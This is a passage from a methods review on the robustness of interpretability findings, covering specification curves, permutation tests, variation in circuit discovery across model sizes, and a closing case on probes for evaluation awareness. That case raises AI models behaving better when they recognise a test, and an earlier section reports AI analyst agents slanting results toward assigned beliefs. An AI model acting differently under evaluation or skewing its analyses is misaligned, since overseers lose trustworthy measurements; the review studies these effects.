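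Poldrack's *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* gives a real example of this kind of breakdown. It relates bill length to bill depth in 333 penguins using 48 statistical models. Most models gave a positive relationship, but some gave a significant negative one. Every negative result came from a model that left out species. Within each species, longer bills are deeper, but differences between the species reverse the relationship in the pooled data. The majority was right here partly because two of the three ways of handling species took it into account. With a different list of options, the negative results could have been the majority.

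Pooling can also reverse a comparison. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones. Among circuits of the same size, they looked more stable, with 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. The pooled figure for random circuits was low because large random circuits all gave the same statement.

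Breaking down the results by analysis choice won't always identify a single cause. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, reanalysed a study of how automated testing affects code review. Nine choices gave 3,072 analyses. Only six reproduced the published result, and each choice could change the result.

### Testing the whole curve

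Chance patterns in the data can make many specifications agree. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate how much agreement chance would produce by comparing the observed curve with curves from data without the effect. In one example, they reanalyzed a paper that reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any link between names and deaths but keeps everything else about the data, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets.

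They summarise each curve in three ways: the median effect, the share of estimates with the majority sign, and the share that have that sign and are statistically significant. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled datasets with a summary at least as extreme as that of the real dataset. Their other example is an experiment in which employers received fictitious job applications, some under distinctively Black names.

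| Summary | Hurricane names | Job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 3.1 points fewer callbacks (p < 0.002) |
| Dominant sign | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) |
| Dominant sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |

In the hurricane data, nearly 99% of the estimates have the same sign, but this is weak evidence of an effect. The specifications aren't independent, because they all use the same storms and many differ in only one detail. A chance pattern in those storms pushes most of the estimates in the same direction. In the discrimination data, all 90 estimates have the same sign, and even that isn't significant. The p-value is 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so all 90 estimates also shared a sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The evidence for discrimination comes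 from the other two summaries.

The joint test can also work when the p-values of individual specifications are unreliable. In a supplement to *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) simulated data with no effect and analysed it with five regressions whose assumptions were false. Each regression alone gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test's false-positive rate stayed at or just above 5%, because the same faults affected the simulated null curves.

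### Shuffling model sizes

To test a claim about model size, the researcher shuffles the parameter counts among the models, keeps each model's 54 effects together, and recomputes the 54 rank correlations. This needs no new model runs. Shuffling the prompt labels instead would only test whether the models show the effect at all.

A small series has so few possible orders that the researcher can try them all.

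| Models | Possible orders | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 |

A two-sided test treats an order of the models and its reverse as equally extreme, so the smallest p-value for four models is 2/24. Adding specifications doesn't lower this limit, because it doesn't add orders. The limit also applies to each specification alone, so the third of Simonsohn and colleagues' summaries is useless with four models.

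Gao and Xiao (2026) faced a similar limit in *When AI Analysts Disagree* when they tested the effect of a policy change. They compared the real date of the change with 50 placebo dates, so their p-value couldn't be lower than 0.02, even though they ran 192 specifications.

The same reasoning applies to the 18 positive trends under the per-model filter. The specifications share six models, so their agreement is not as unlikely as that of 18 independent coin tosses, which would all match only once in about 131,000 trials. If all 18 ranked the models in the same order by effect, every reshuffling of the sizes would also give 18 trends with the same sign. The p-value for the dominant sign would then be 1, or 0.5 if ties counted as half. The median correlation would be more informative because it also reflects how closely the effects follow model size.

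A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which here means that if there is no trend, every assignment of sizes to models is equally likely. This is doubtful when the models come from different families. In that case, the researcher can restrict the shuffling to sizes within each family. Two families of four models give 24 × 24 = 576 combined orders and a smallest possible two-sided p-value of 0.0035, but the result applies only to those two families. The test also doesn't distinguish a real trend from an artefact. If a filter distorts the average more in small models than in large ones, the resulting trend can be highly significant.

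### How much each choice contributes

When several choices matter, researchers can divide the variation in results among them. The documentation for specr, a package for the statistical language R, recommends a multilevel model. For the example grid, it would be

$$T = \mu + a_{\text{layer}} + b_{\text{position}} + c_{\text{metric}} + d_{\text{filter}} + e,$$

where $T$ is a specification's trend statistic, $\mu$ is the overall average, and each of the next four terms is the shift that comes from one choice. The last term, $e$, is whatever these shifts leave unexplained. The model estimates a variance for each term, and dividing by the total gives that choice's share. In the package's example of 192 specifications, the choice of outcome variable accounts for 89.8% of the variance.

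In a fully crossed grid, a simpler way to calculate each choice's share of the variance is to use the average result for each option. If positive trends score 1 and negative trends score 0, the 54 scores have a variance of 0.233. The averages for the three filters are 0.50, 1.00 and 0.39, and their variance is 0.071, or 30% of the total. The layer rule and the metric account for 0.3% each, and position accounts for none. A real analysis would use the correlations themselves, since their signs don't show how strong each trend is.

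The remaining 69% comes from interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, changing the layer rule never changes the sign under the per-model filter, but sometimes does under the other two filters. Rerunning the same specifications on the same stored numbers would give identical results, so this remainder isn't random noise. To find which combinations matter, the researcher can add terms for pairs of choices to the statistical model.

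Each choice's share of the variance depends on which result the researcher analyses. In Mahale's study, the combination of how to disable components and how to corrupt the prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size, and the evaluation metric for only 0.7%. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the final statements more than fixing any other choice did, from 73% of pairs to 59%. A choice's share also depends on its listed options, since adding an extreme one increases the share.

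### When a choice changes the ranking of models

A choice can have a large effect on the scores without affecting the comparison between models. These scores are invented:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** small model | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Case A:** large model | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Case B:** small model | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Case B:** large model | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In case A, the metric explains 80% of the variance in the scores, but the large model is ahead by 0.10 on both metrics. In case B, the metric explains 50% and an interaction between model and metric explains the other 50%, and the ranking depends on which metric the researcher uses. An interaction can also widen or narrow the gap without changing the ranking.

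If a choice shifted every model's score by the same amount, all the specifications would give the same trend. Any variation among the 54 trend statistics is therefore a sign that the choices affect some models more than others. An analysis of the models' raw scores should include a term for the interaction between model and choice, because a choice can explain much of the variance in those scores by shifting all models equally, without changing the trend.

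Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava (2025), in *How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?*, found such reversals when they compared neural networks with brain scans processed in 52 different ways. They tested whether vision models, language models or models trained on both images and text best matched activity in several brain regions. In the parahippocampal area, the image-and-text models matched better than the vision models under 13 of the 52 processing methods. The vision models did better under another 13, and in ten of those their advantage over both other classes was significant. Under a third group of 13, the language models did better than the vision models.

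An average over all 52 would still put one class first, but which one would depend on how many versions of each processing method the list contained. When rankings reverse like this, reporting the ranking under each option is more informative.

### Grids too large to run

Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of a few thousand specifications when a grid is too large to run in full. Even 1,000 randomly sampled specifications are enough to estimate the share of positive trends to within about three percentage points. In a comparison across sizes, researchers have to run each sampled specification on every model, because otherwise a difference between two sizes could come from a difference between their specifications.

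Random sampling is still expensive when every specification requires a new training run. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, sample more selectively:

1. Run an initial set of specifications spread evenly over the possible settings.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.
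3. Run the next batch where it should reduce the total uncertainty most.
4. Repeat until the result is clear enough.

This differs from tuning, which concentrates on settings that seem likely to score well. Bell and colleagues tried both approaches on two settings of a cancer classifier, giving each approach 23 runs after a shared start. Tuning pointed to one small region of high accuracy. The exploratory approach showed that this region was part of a long plateau on which many combinations worked equally well.

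They also used it to examine a dispute over two training methods, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, across 96 combinations of two settings. SGD was more accurate over a broad middle range of learning rates and Adam was more accurate elsewhere, though this was less certain at the highest rates. A setting's main effect is the share of variance it explains alone, and its total effect adds its interactions with other settings. The learning rate had a main effect of 0.990 and a total effect of 0.996, so the other setting had almost no effect, even through its interaction with the learning rate.

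In a second study, accuracy correlated only weakly with learning rate (0.08) and batch size (−0.2) taken separately. The fitted surface showed that accuracy did not drop when the two rose together, which analysing one choice at a time would miss. The formal test for this interaction was much less decisive, favouring it by only about 1.7 to 1.

A Gaussian process works best for numerical choices, such as relative depth or the level of recovery that defines a circuit. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so it could miss a mechanism confined to one or two layers. Running all 54 specifications in the grid is simpler than fitting a Gaussian process.

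### Multiverses built by AI agents

Many AI agents can build a multiverse by analysing the same data independently, or a few can build one by listing the choices and then running the combinations.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* took the first approach, with 4,946 runs on three datasets. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs. Agents given the strongest instructions to look for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible.

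Agents can slant an analysis even when they aren't told to find a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, the gap between the two sides was 0.020 in the real data and still 0.008 after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relationship.

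Miao and colleagues propose using agents to detect such selection. Their m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the results that human teams had reported on the immigration question, 13.5% had an estimated m-value below 0.05. Selective reporting could explain some of the excess over 5%, but the excess could also arise if the agents consider a narrower range of analyses than people do.

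Gao and Xiao found evidence of such a narrower range. In a pilot study, 150 agents tested six hypotheses about the same stock market data. All 150 fitted a linear trend, while 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had used a method based on relative changes. The agents still disagreed, mostly over a few choices. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance. Feedback from AI reviewers left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced disagreement within groups using similar measures, but mainly because the agents copied those reports.

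Gao and Xiao therefore switched to the second approach and gave each agent a different job. One agent reproduces the published result, and then another lists possible choices. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chooses the significance test before seeing any estimates. A fourth runs the grid, and a fifth reviews its code. The reviewers caught serious mistakes, including an invalid shuffling procedure labelled as a randomisation test.

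They applied this to ten published papers and obtained 1,755 estimates, at a median cost of $56 per paper. They recorded how many specifications gave an estimate with the same sign as the published one, and how many of those "survived", meaning the estimate was also significant.

| Paper | Published sign | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

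Across the ten papers, the direction of an effect was generally much more robust than its statistical significance. Five of the papers made an explicit claim about robustness that the data contradicted.

The results also depended on which AI model built the grid. When Gao and Xiao repeated the process with another company's model, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, survival was 10% in the first grid and 46% in the second, because the second model never proposed a control that the first had applied throughout. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models. None of these studies involved interpretability, so researchers who use agents for a comparison across model sizes should check the list of choices themselves.

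A fixed list can also miss choices that agents make while writing code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* fell outside its predefined categories. The ForkSCOPE system recovers choices from the agents' code and reports, groups equivalent ones, and flags those that appear in the code but not in the written report. It hides each option's effect on the outcome from reviewers, so they can judge the options without knowing which would favour a particular conclusion.

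### Errors that every specification shares

In Gao and Xiao's Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion. But 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the action under study took place. Their agreement came largely from a shared fault, which a specification curve alone would not have revealed.

The 54-specification grid has a similar weakness. All three layer rules patch one layer at a time, which understates the effect of a mechanism that deeper models spread over more layers. All 54 trends could therefore be negative even if the mechanism doesn't weaken with model size, and the joint test would make the false trend look well established. Patching a band of layers together would reveal the problem, but the researcher has to think of including that specification.

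A specification curve also doesn't show which analysis is right. For Gao and Xiao's Paper H, none of the 180 specifications was significant under the test that their validating agent chose. The second company's model preferred a different test, under which 38% of its specifications were significant. Gao and Xiao note that the two tests answer different questions.

The same is true of the pair filters, so the 18 positive trends under one filter and the seven under another don't contradict each other. Simonsohn and colleagues write that "only an expert, not an algorithm" can identify the valid analyses, and they expect different experts to choose different sets.

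## Checking that differences between sizes exceed variation within one model

A simple way to check a claimed difference between model sizes is to reanalyse one model with new prompts, another random seed or a different search method, and see how much the result changes. If it changes as much as it does between the smaller and larger models, the comparison provides no evidence of an effect of size.

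### How to make the check

Suppose patching a head has an average effect of 0.40 logits in a small model and 0.46 in a large one, and each average has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompt sets. If the prompts for each model are drawn independently, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx0.07$, which is more than the gap of 0.06. If the models share prompts, a hard set may lower both averages, in which case the difference will vary less. The researcher should then repeatedly draw a new set of prompts, test both models on it, and recompute the difference.

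The same is true of changes of method, since a change that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them. Large variation within one model therefore undermines the comparison most when the two models were analysed differently, or when chance affects each model separately.

Researchers need to measure this variation in every model, because it can differ greatly even between models of the same size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed random attention heads as a control for removing selected ones. In Pythia 1B, the first random seed raised the score from a baseline of 4% to 36%. Eight more seeds gave an average of 8%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points, so a single seed was enough.

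Some trends across model sizes pass this check. Trott found that preceding-token heads developed earlier and more steeply in larger Pythia models, and both patterns held across random seeds.

### One model, many descriptions

Mahale's study of GPT-2 small shows how much the description of a single mechanism can vary. It covers only the name task and seven preregistered choices, including the search objective, how to disable components, how to corrupt the prompts, the metric and the random seed. One of the seven search objectives didn't run on the software library's standard version of the task, which reduced the planned 18,480 specifications to 15,840.

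Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 73.2% of pairs led to different claims about the layers and the number of components involved. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of the results. One of the two most common claims located the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Two teams could therefore analyse the same model once each and conclude that the mechanism had moved. If one team had used a larger model, the difference would have looked like an effect of size.

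Fixing the metric still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement, compared with 27.1% when circuit size was held fixed and left out of the claim. A threshold rule picked the size of each circuit, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so circuit size was an outcome of the analysis rather than one of the seven choices.

The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks:

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Pairs of the same size that disagree |
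|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 to 2,000 | 2,377 | 34–58%, depending on size |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% |

Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, about 45% of same-size pairs disagreed, while the largest circuits always led to the same claim. The overall disagreement rate of 27% is mostly an average of 45% and zero, because pairs of 10-edge circuits and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits make up 89% of all same-size pairs. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more also always led to the same claim, so agreement at that size is little evidence about the mechanism.

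Circuit size also distorted the comparison between claims about circuits and the circuits' behavior. Across all circuit sizes, the claims disagreed 33 percentage points more often than the circuits' results on individual examples did. With size held fixed, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, including five where the claims disagreed less often than the results.

The 73.2% is calculated only from the specifications that passed the threshold rule. The rule discarded 52.3% of all specifications, unevenly across metrics, so the remaining set is not the balanced grid that Mahale planned. The options also came from one software library, and Mahale expects more disagreement across the full range of published methods.

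Mahale makes no claim about model size. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 circuit searches and three random seeds instead of five, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Even if run, the replication would not compare sizes within one family, because Pythia-160M belongs to a different family from the original model.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

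Makou and colleagues concluded that their 75 copying circuits performed the same computation despite different wiring, while Mahale concluded that the name-task circuits in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable.

In the copying study, Makou and colleagues gave each of the five Pythia models five sets of prompts. Four sets used tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth mixed them. They extracted three circuits per set, with fresh prompts each time, and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Within one band, the average overlap was 0.79 in the 70M model and 0.38 in the 1.4B model. Comparing circuits from different bands lowered it by only another 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the difference between circuits was present even when the frequency band stayed the same.

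Despite this, a circuit from one set of prompts had 99–102% of its original accuracy on another set from the same band. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own.

This test can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

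Mahale's circuits overlapped much less, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time, but that figure includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The circuits had similar accuracy, but the examples they got right overlapped barely more than chance would predict.

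The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The copying circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in models of 160M and above, but they were also much more accurate than the other study's circuits. Circuits with average accuracies between 88% and 96% would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the copying circuits succeed on the same examples, and the case for interchangeability rests mainly on the transfer tests, which compare average accuracy.

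The two studies also varied different things. In their main analysis, Makou and colleagues varied the prompts but used one search method, and every circuit it found in models of 160M parameters and above kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the search method and included circuits with about 51% accuracy, which barely work and so have little function to share.

The copying study includes a smaller test of what happens when the method changes. Its main method, the edge-deleting search, is called ACDC. A faster method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), estimates every edge's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring edges. With the same number of edges, the two gave these results:

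| Model | Accuracy of ACDC circuit | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 24% | 0.60 |
| 160M | 92% | 15% | 0.42 |
| 410M | 96% | 9% | 0.32 |
| 1B | 93% | 6% | 0.36 |
| 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 0.28 |

With EAP-IG, accuracy falls at every step up in size, a rank correlation of −1, compared with +0.3 for ACDC. To keep half of the model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in the 70M model and five times as many in the 1.4B. Makou and colleagues also tested the EAP-IG circuits across frequency bands and found no consistent advantage for the band a circuit came from. The advantage never exceeded 4.6 percentage points, even in larger EAP-IG circuits that kept at least half of the model's accuracy, so their conclusion about frequency bands isn't specific to ACDC. But a study that looked only at the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with these edge counts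 could have reported that copying circuits break down as models grow.

Some measurements in this study vary more between sizes than within them. Model size accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the functional measures, and frequency band accounted for 3.4%. This comparison covers only one source of variation within a model, and it doesn't show that the mechanism changed. Makou and colleagues think the differences between sizes most likely come from how well each model does the task, since the 70M model reaches only 30–67% accuracy.

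Such large gaps between models also create false relationships when researchers pool models of different sizes. Across all models, the share of a circuit's edges that appear in all five conditions correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's share of the network, but the average correlation within a single model was 0.01.

### Resampling the prompts

The most direct way to measure chance variation is to bootstrap, which means drawing a new dataset from the original prompts, with replacement, and rerunning the whole search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times per task with EAP-IG, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

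The average overlap between bootstrap circuits was 0.56, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Overlap was about 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, but the paraphrasing figure excludes subject–verb agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the bootstrap figure.

They traced part of the problem to individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the faster gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to 10% of the mean. But a circuit search keeps or drops each edge based on its average, so even a small error can change the result for edges near the cut-off.

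Changing the settings also changed the results. Across seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the name-task circuit had between 3 and 12 edges. A fourfold difference between two model sizes would therefore mean little if the settings differed too. These circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69–82% of examples, so their instability may not carry over to circuits that match the model well.

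Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small and concluded that finding reliable circuits gets harder in more capable models. That comparison confounds size with model family. Within Pythia, the overlap between ACDC circuits also fell as models grew, from 0.79 to 0.38. Lower chance overlap accounts for some of this drop, but less than half. Two random circuits that each contain 31% of the edges (as in the 70M model) have an expected overlap of about 0.18, compared with 0.01 for circuits with 2.8% (as in the 1.4B model).

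Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found the opposite trend in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Circuits in larger Pythia models tended to keep more of the same components from one training checkpoint to the next. Makou and colleagues instead redrew the prompts and counted shared edges. A claim that circuits become more stable with size therefore needs to specify the kind of change, such as further training or a new set of prompts.

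### Noise and real differences between prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied that some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG scores edges. The method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is an activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there (how much the output changes per unit of activation), the score is

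$$\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k.$$

This gives every step equal weight, even if most of the activation's change happens in one of them. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first of two steps and from 3 to 4 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. The contribution is $1\times3+5\times1=8$, which is CEAP's score, while EAP-IG gives $4\times3=12$.

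Wu and colleagues drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, circuits found with CEAP on different sets overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG. A better scoring method can therefore reduce the variation within one model before anyone compares sizes.

Other variation reflects real differences between prompts. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that matched the prompts' templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. A circuit extracted from mixed templates therefore averages several circuits, and its composition depends on the mix. Méloux and colleagues may have seen little effect from paraphrasing because they compared circuits for whole datasets,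 which can hide differences between single prompts. Researchers comparing model sizes should extract a circuit for each template in every model and check whether the difference between sizes holds within templates.

Counting how often each edge is selected can help separate stable edges from accidental ones. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across a range of analysis settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. However, the cut-off for "core" can itself create a trend across model sizes. In the copying study, edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model, then 67%, 53%, 45% and 14% as size increased to 1.4B. The shared mechanism seems to weaken with size under this strict cut-off, but edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model from 160M up.

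### Scores for automated explanations

Chance variation matters just as much in studies of whether larger models have more interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To score a feature, one language model reads text that activates it and writes an explanation, and another tests how well that explanation predicts where the feature is active.

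Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined four such scores on Pythia-160M and the 8B model Apertus. They varied four pipeline choices (the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations) and compared three types of SAE. For every score, the four choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE, and sometimes one choice alone did. In Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in the "simulation" score, which measures how well predicted activations match real ones, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

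They also calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of a score's variance that comes from lasting differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Simulation: Pythia, Apertus | Detection: Pythia, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
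| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

The "detection" score measures how well the explanation distinguishes text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Neither score ranked the features reliably when the examples were redrawn, and the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Low reliability across bodies of text is harder to interpret, because a feature may really be specific to one kind of text.

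Averages over many features varied less. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four bodies of text, while the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test the effect of model size, but their results suggest that a gap of 0.10 in mean simulation score between a small and a large model could come entirely from using different text. They also suggest that comparing each model's ten "best" features would be close to comparing random features.

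### Similar algorithms and growing circuits

Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They claimed that larger models seem to use much the same algorithm for the name task, and that circuit size rises with model size. These two claims fare differently when we compare the differences between sizes with the variation within one model.

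The first claim is based on three scores, one for each step of the name-task algorithm: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and producing the answer. Each score is the effect of disabling the heads responsible for that step, as a percentage of the effect of disabling every component that could influence the same point. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, the final step scored above 70% and the other two generally scored above 50%.

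This analysis also uses a threshold, counting a head only if it scored above 10% on a test of its supposed role and its removal lowered the logit difference. But a slightly different cut-off would mainly add or drop the weakest heads, which probably contribute little to the scores. The bigger limitation is that Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in Pythia-160M and then looked for them in larger models. High scores show that those steps are still important in the larger models, but don't rule out additional ones. Tigges and colleagues did find one addition, heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the 160M circuit doesn't use. They also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

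Makou and colleagues criticise the study for working with whole heads rather than individual edges. Keeping all of a component's outgoing edges can make an incomplete circuit look much better. In their own data, it raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 in the 1.4B model. The criticism applies more to the algorithm scores, which were computed by disabling whole heads, than to the circuit search, which selected individual edges.

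The claim about circuit size depends on the threshold used to define the circuit. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance, at first searching circuits with up to 5% of the model's edges. They then counted the heads and MLP blocks in it and averaged the counts over training checkpoints. The correlation between these averages and model size was 0.72 for the name task and subject–verb agreement, 0.60 for gendered pronouns and 0.90 for a task about which year comes later.

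With the six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant, and only the last of these correlations does. Larger models also have more components to include. If every circuit used the same fraction of its model's heads and MLP blocks, circuit size would have a correlation of 0.90 with parameter count, so a constant share would produce even the strongest result. Circuit size varied considerably between checkpoints of one model, with no clear pattern.

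The copying circuits show that the choice of threshold can decide which of two models has the larger circuit. ACDC drops an edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold, which Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model from a series of steps. Moving the threshold by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. The 410M circuits averaged 3,581 edges and the 1.4B circuits averaged 2,277, but the 410M model's threshold was one step lower, which keeps more edges. At that lower threshold, the 1.4B circuits would probably have had between 4,600 and 6,800 edges, more than the 410M circuits.

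How circuit size changes with model size also depends on the task. The average circuit for subject–verb agreement grew at every step up in model size, from 30 edges to 99, 133, 151 and 386, but the copying circuits did not grow steadily.

The finding about circuit size therefore depends much more on a threshold than the finding about the algorithm does. To test the finding about circuit size, a researcher could extract circuits at several levels of recovery in every model, repeat each extraction with new prompts, and check whether the models' ranking by circuit size stays the same.

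## A worked case: does a probe for evaluation awareness strengthen with model size?

Three studies of evaluation awareness used closely related probes and reached different conclusions. One found that the signal strengthens with model size, another found no common trend, and the third found that the trend depends on the wording of the prompts. The question matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

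### How the probe produces a score

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built the original probe for one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, and made two prompts from each, one ending with the answer Yes and the other with No. The direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts at the answer token, as in Manek's later study.

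They tested the direction on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Half are multiple-choice questions labelled as testing, and half are real user requests labelled as deployment. For each item, they projected every token's activation onto the direction and averaged the projections.

The direction comes from answer tokens but the test uses all tokens, so either class may score higher. The score in dispute is therefore the largest distance from chance at any layer $\ell$:

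$$s=\max_\ell\,\lvert\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\rvert.$$

AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both give $s=0.2$. Like any score from a search over layers, $s$ is above zero even without a signal.

The choice of contrasting prompts made a large difference even within the single model Nguyen and colleagues studied. They built directions from six sets of prompts, and the best AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 depending on the set.

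### A rise in one study and mixed trends in another

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the probe to 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 0.27B to 70B parameters. They reported that the score rises predictably with size, following a power law. Their main evidence is a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) gives the correlation between their scores and model size as 0.600, so size accounts for 36% of the variance in the scores. This shows a clear upward tendency but doesn't establish a power law. Much of the comparison is also between families. Although Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report testing 15 models, they name only ten: five sizes of Gemma, two of Phi-3, two of Llama and one of GPT-OSS.

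Manek took more sizes from fewer families and obtained these results:

| Family | Sizes | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | 0.33, 0.96, 0.97, 0.56, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | 0.89, 0.98, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 | 0.38, 0.43 |

The peak AUROC falls with each increase in size in Gemma, but this is weak evidence because there are only three sizes. In Qwen, its rank correlation with size is −0.09, so there is essentially no trend. Across all 11 models, the correlation with the logarithm of size is about −0.55, but it shrinks to about −0.20 without Llama 1B and Gemma 27B, which have the highest and lowest scores. These results are good evidence against a power law that holds in every family, but much weaker evidence that the score falls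 with size.

Manek's other claim, that the peak moves from late to early layers, rests mainly on Qwen.

### The decision to exclude Qwen

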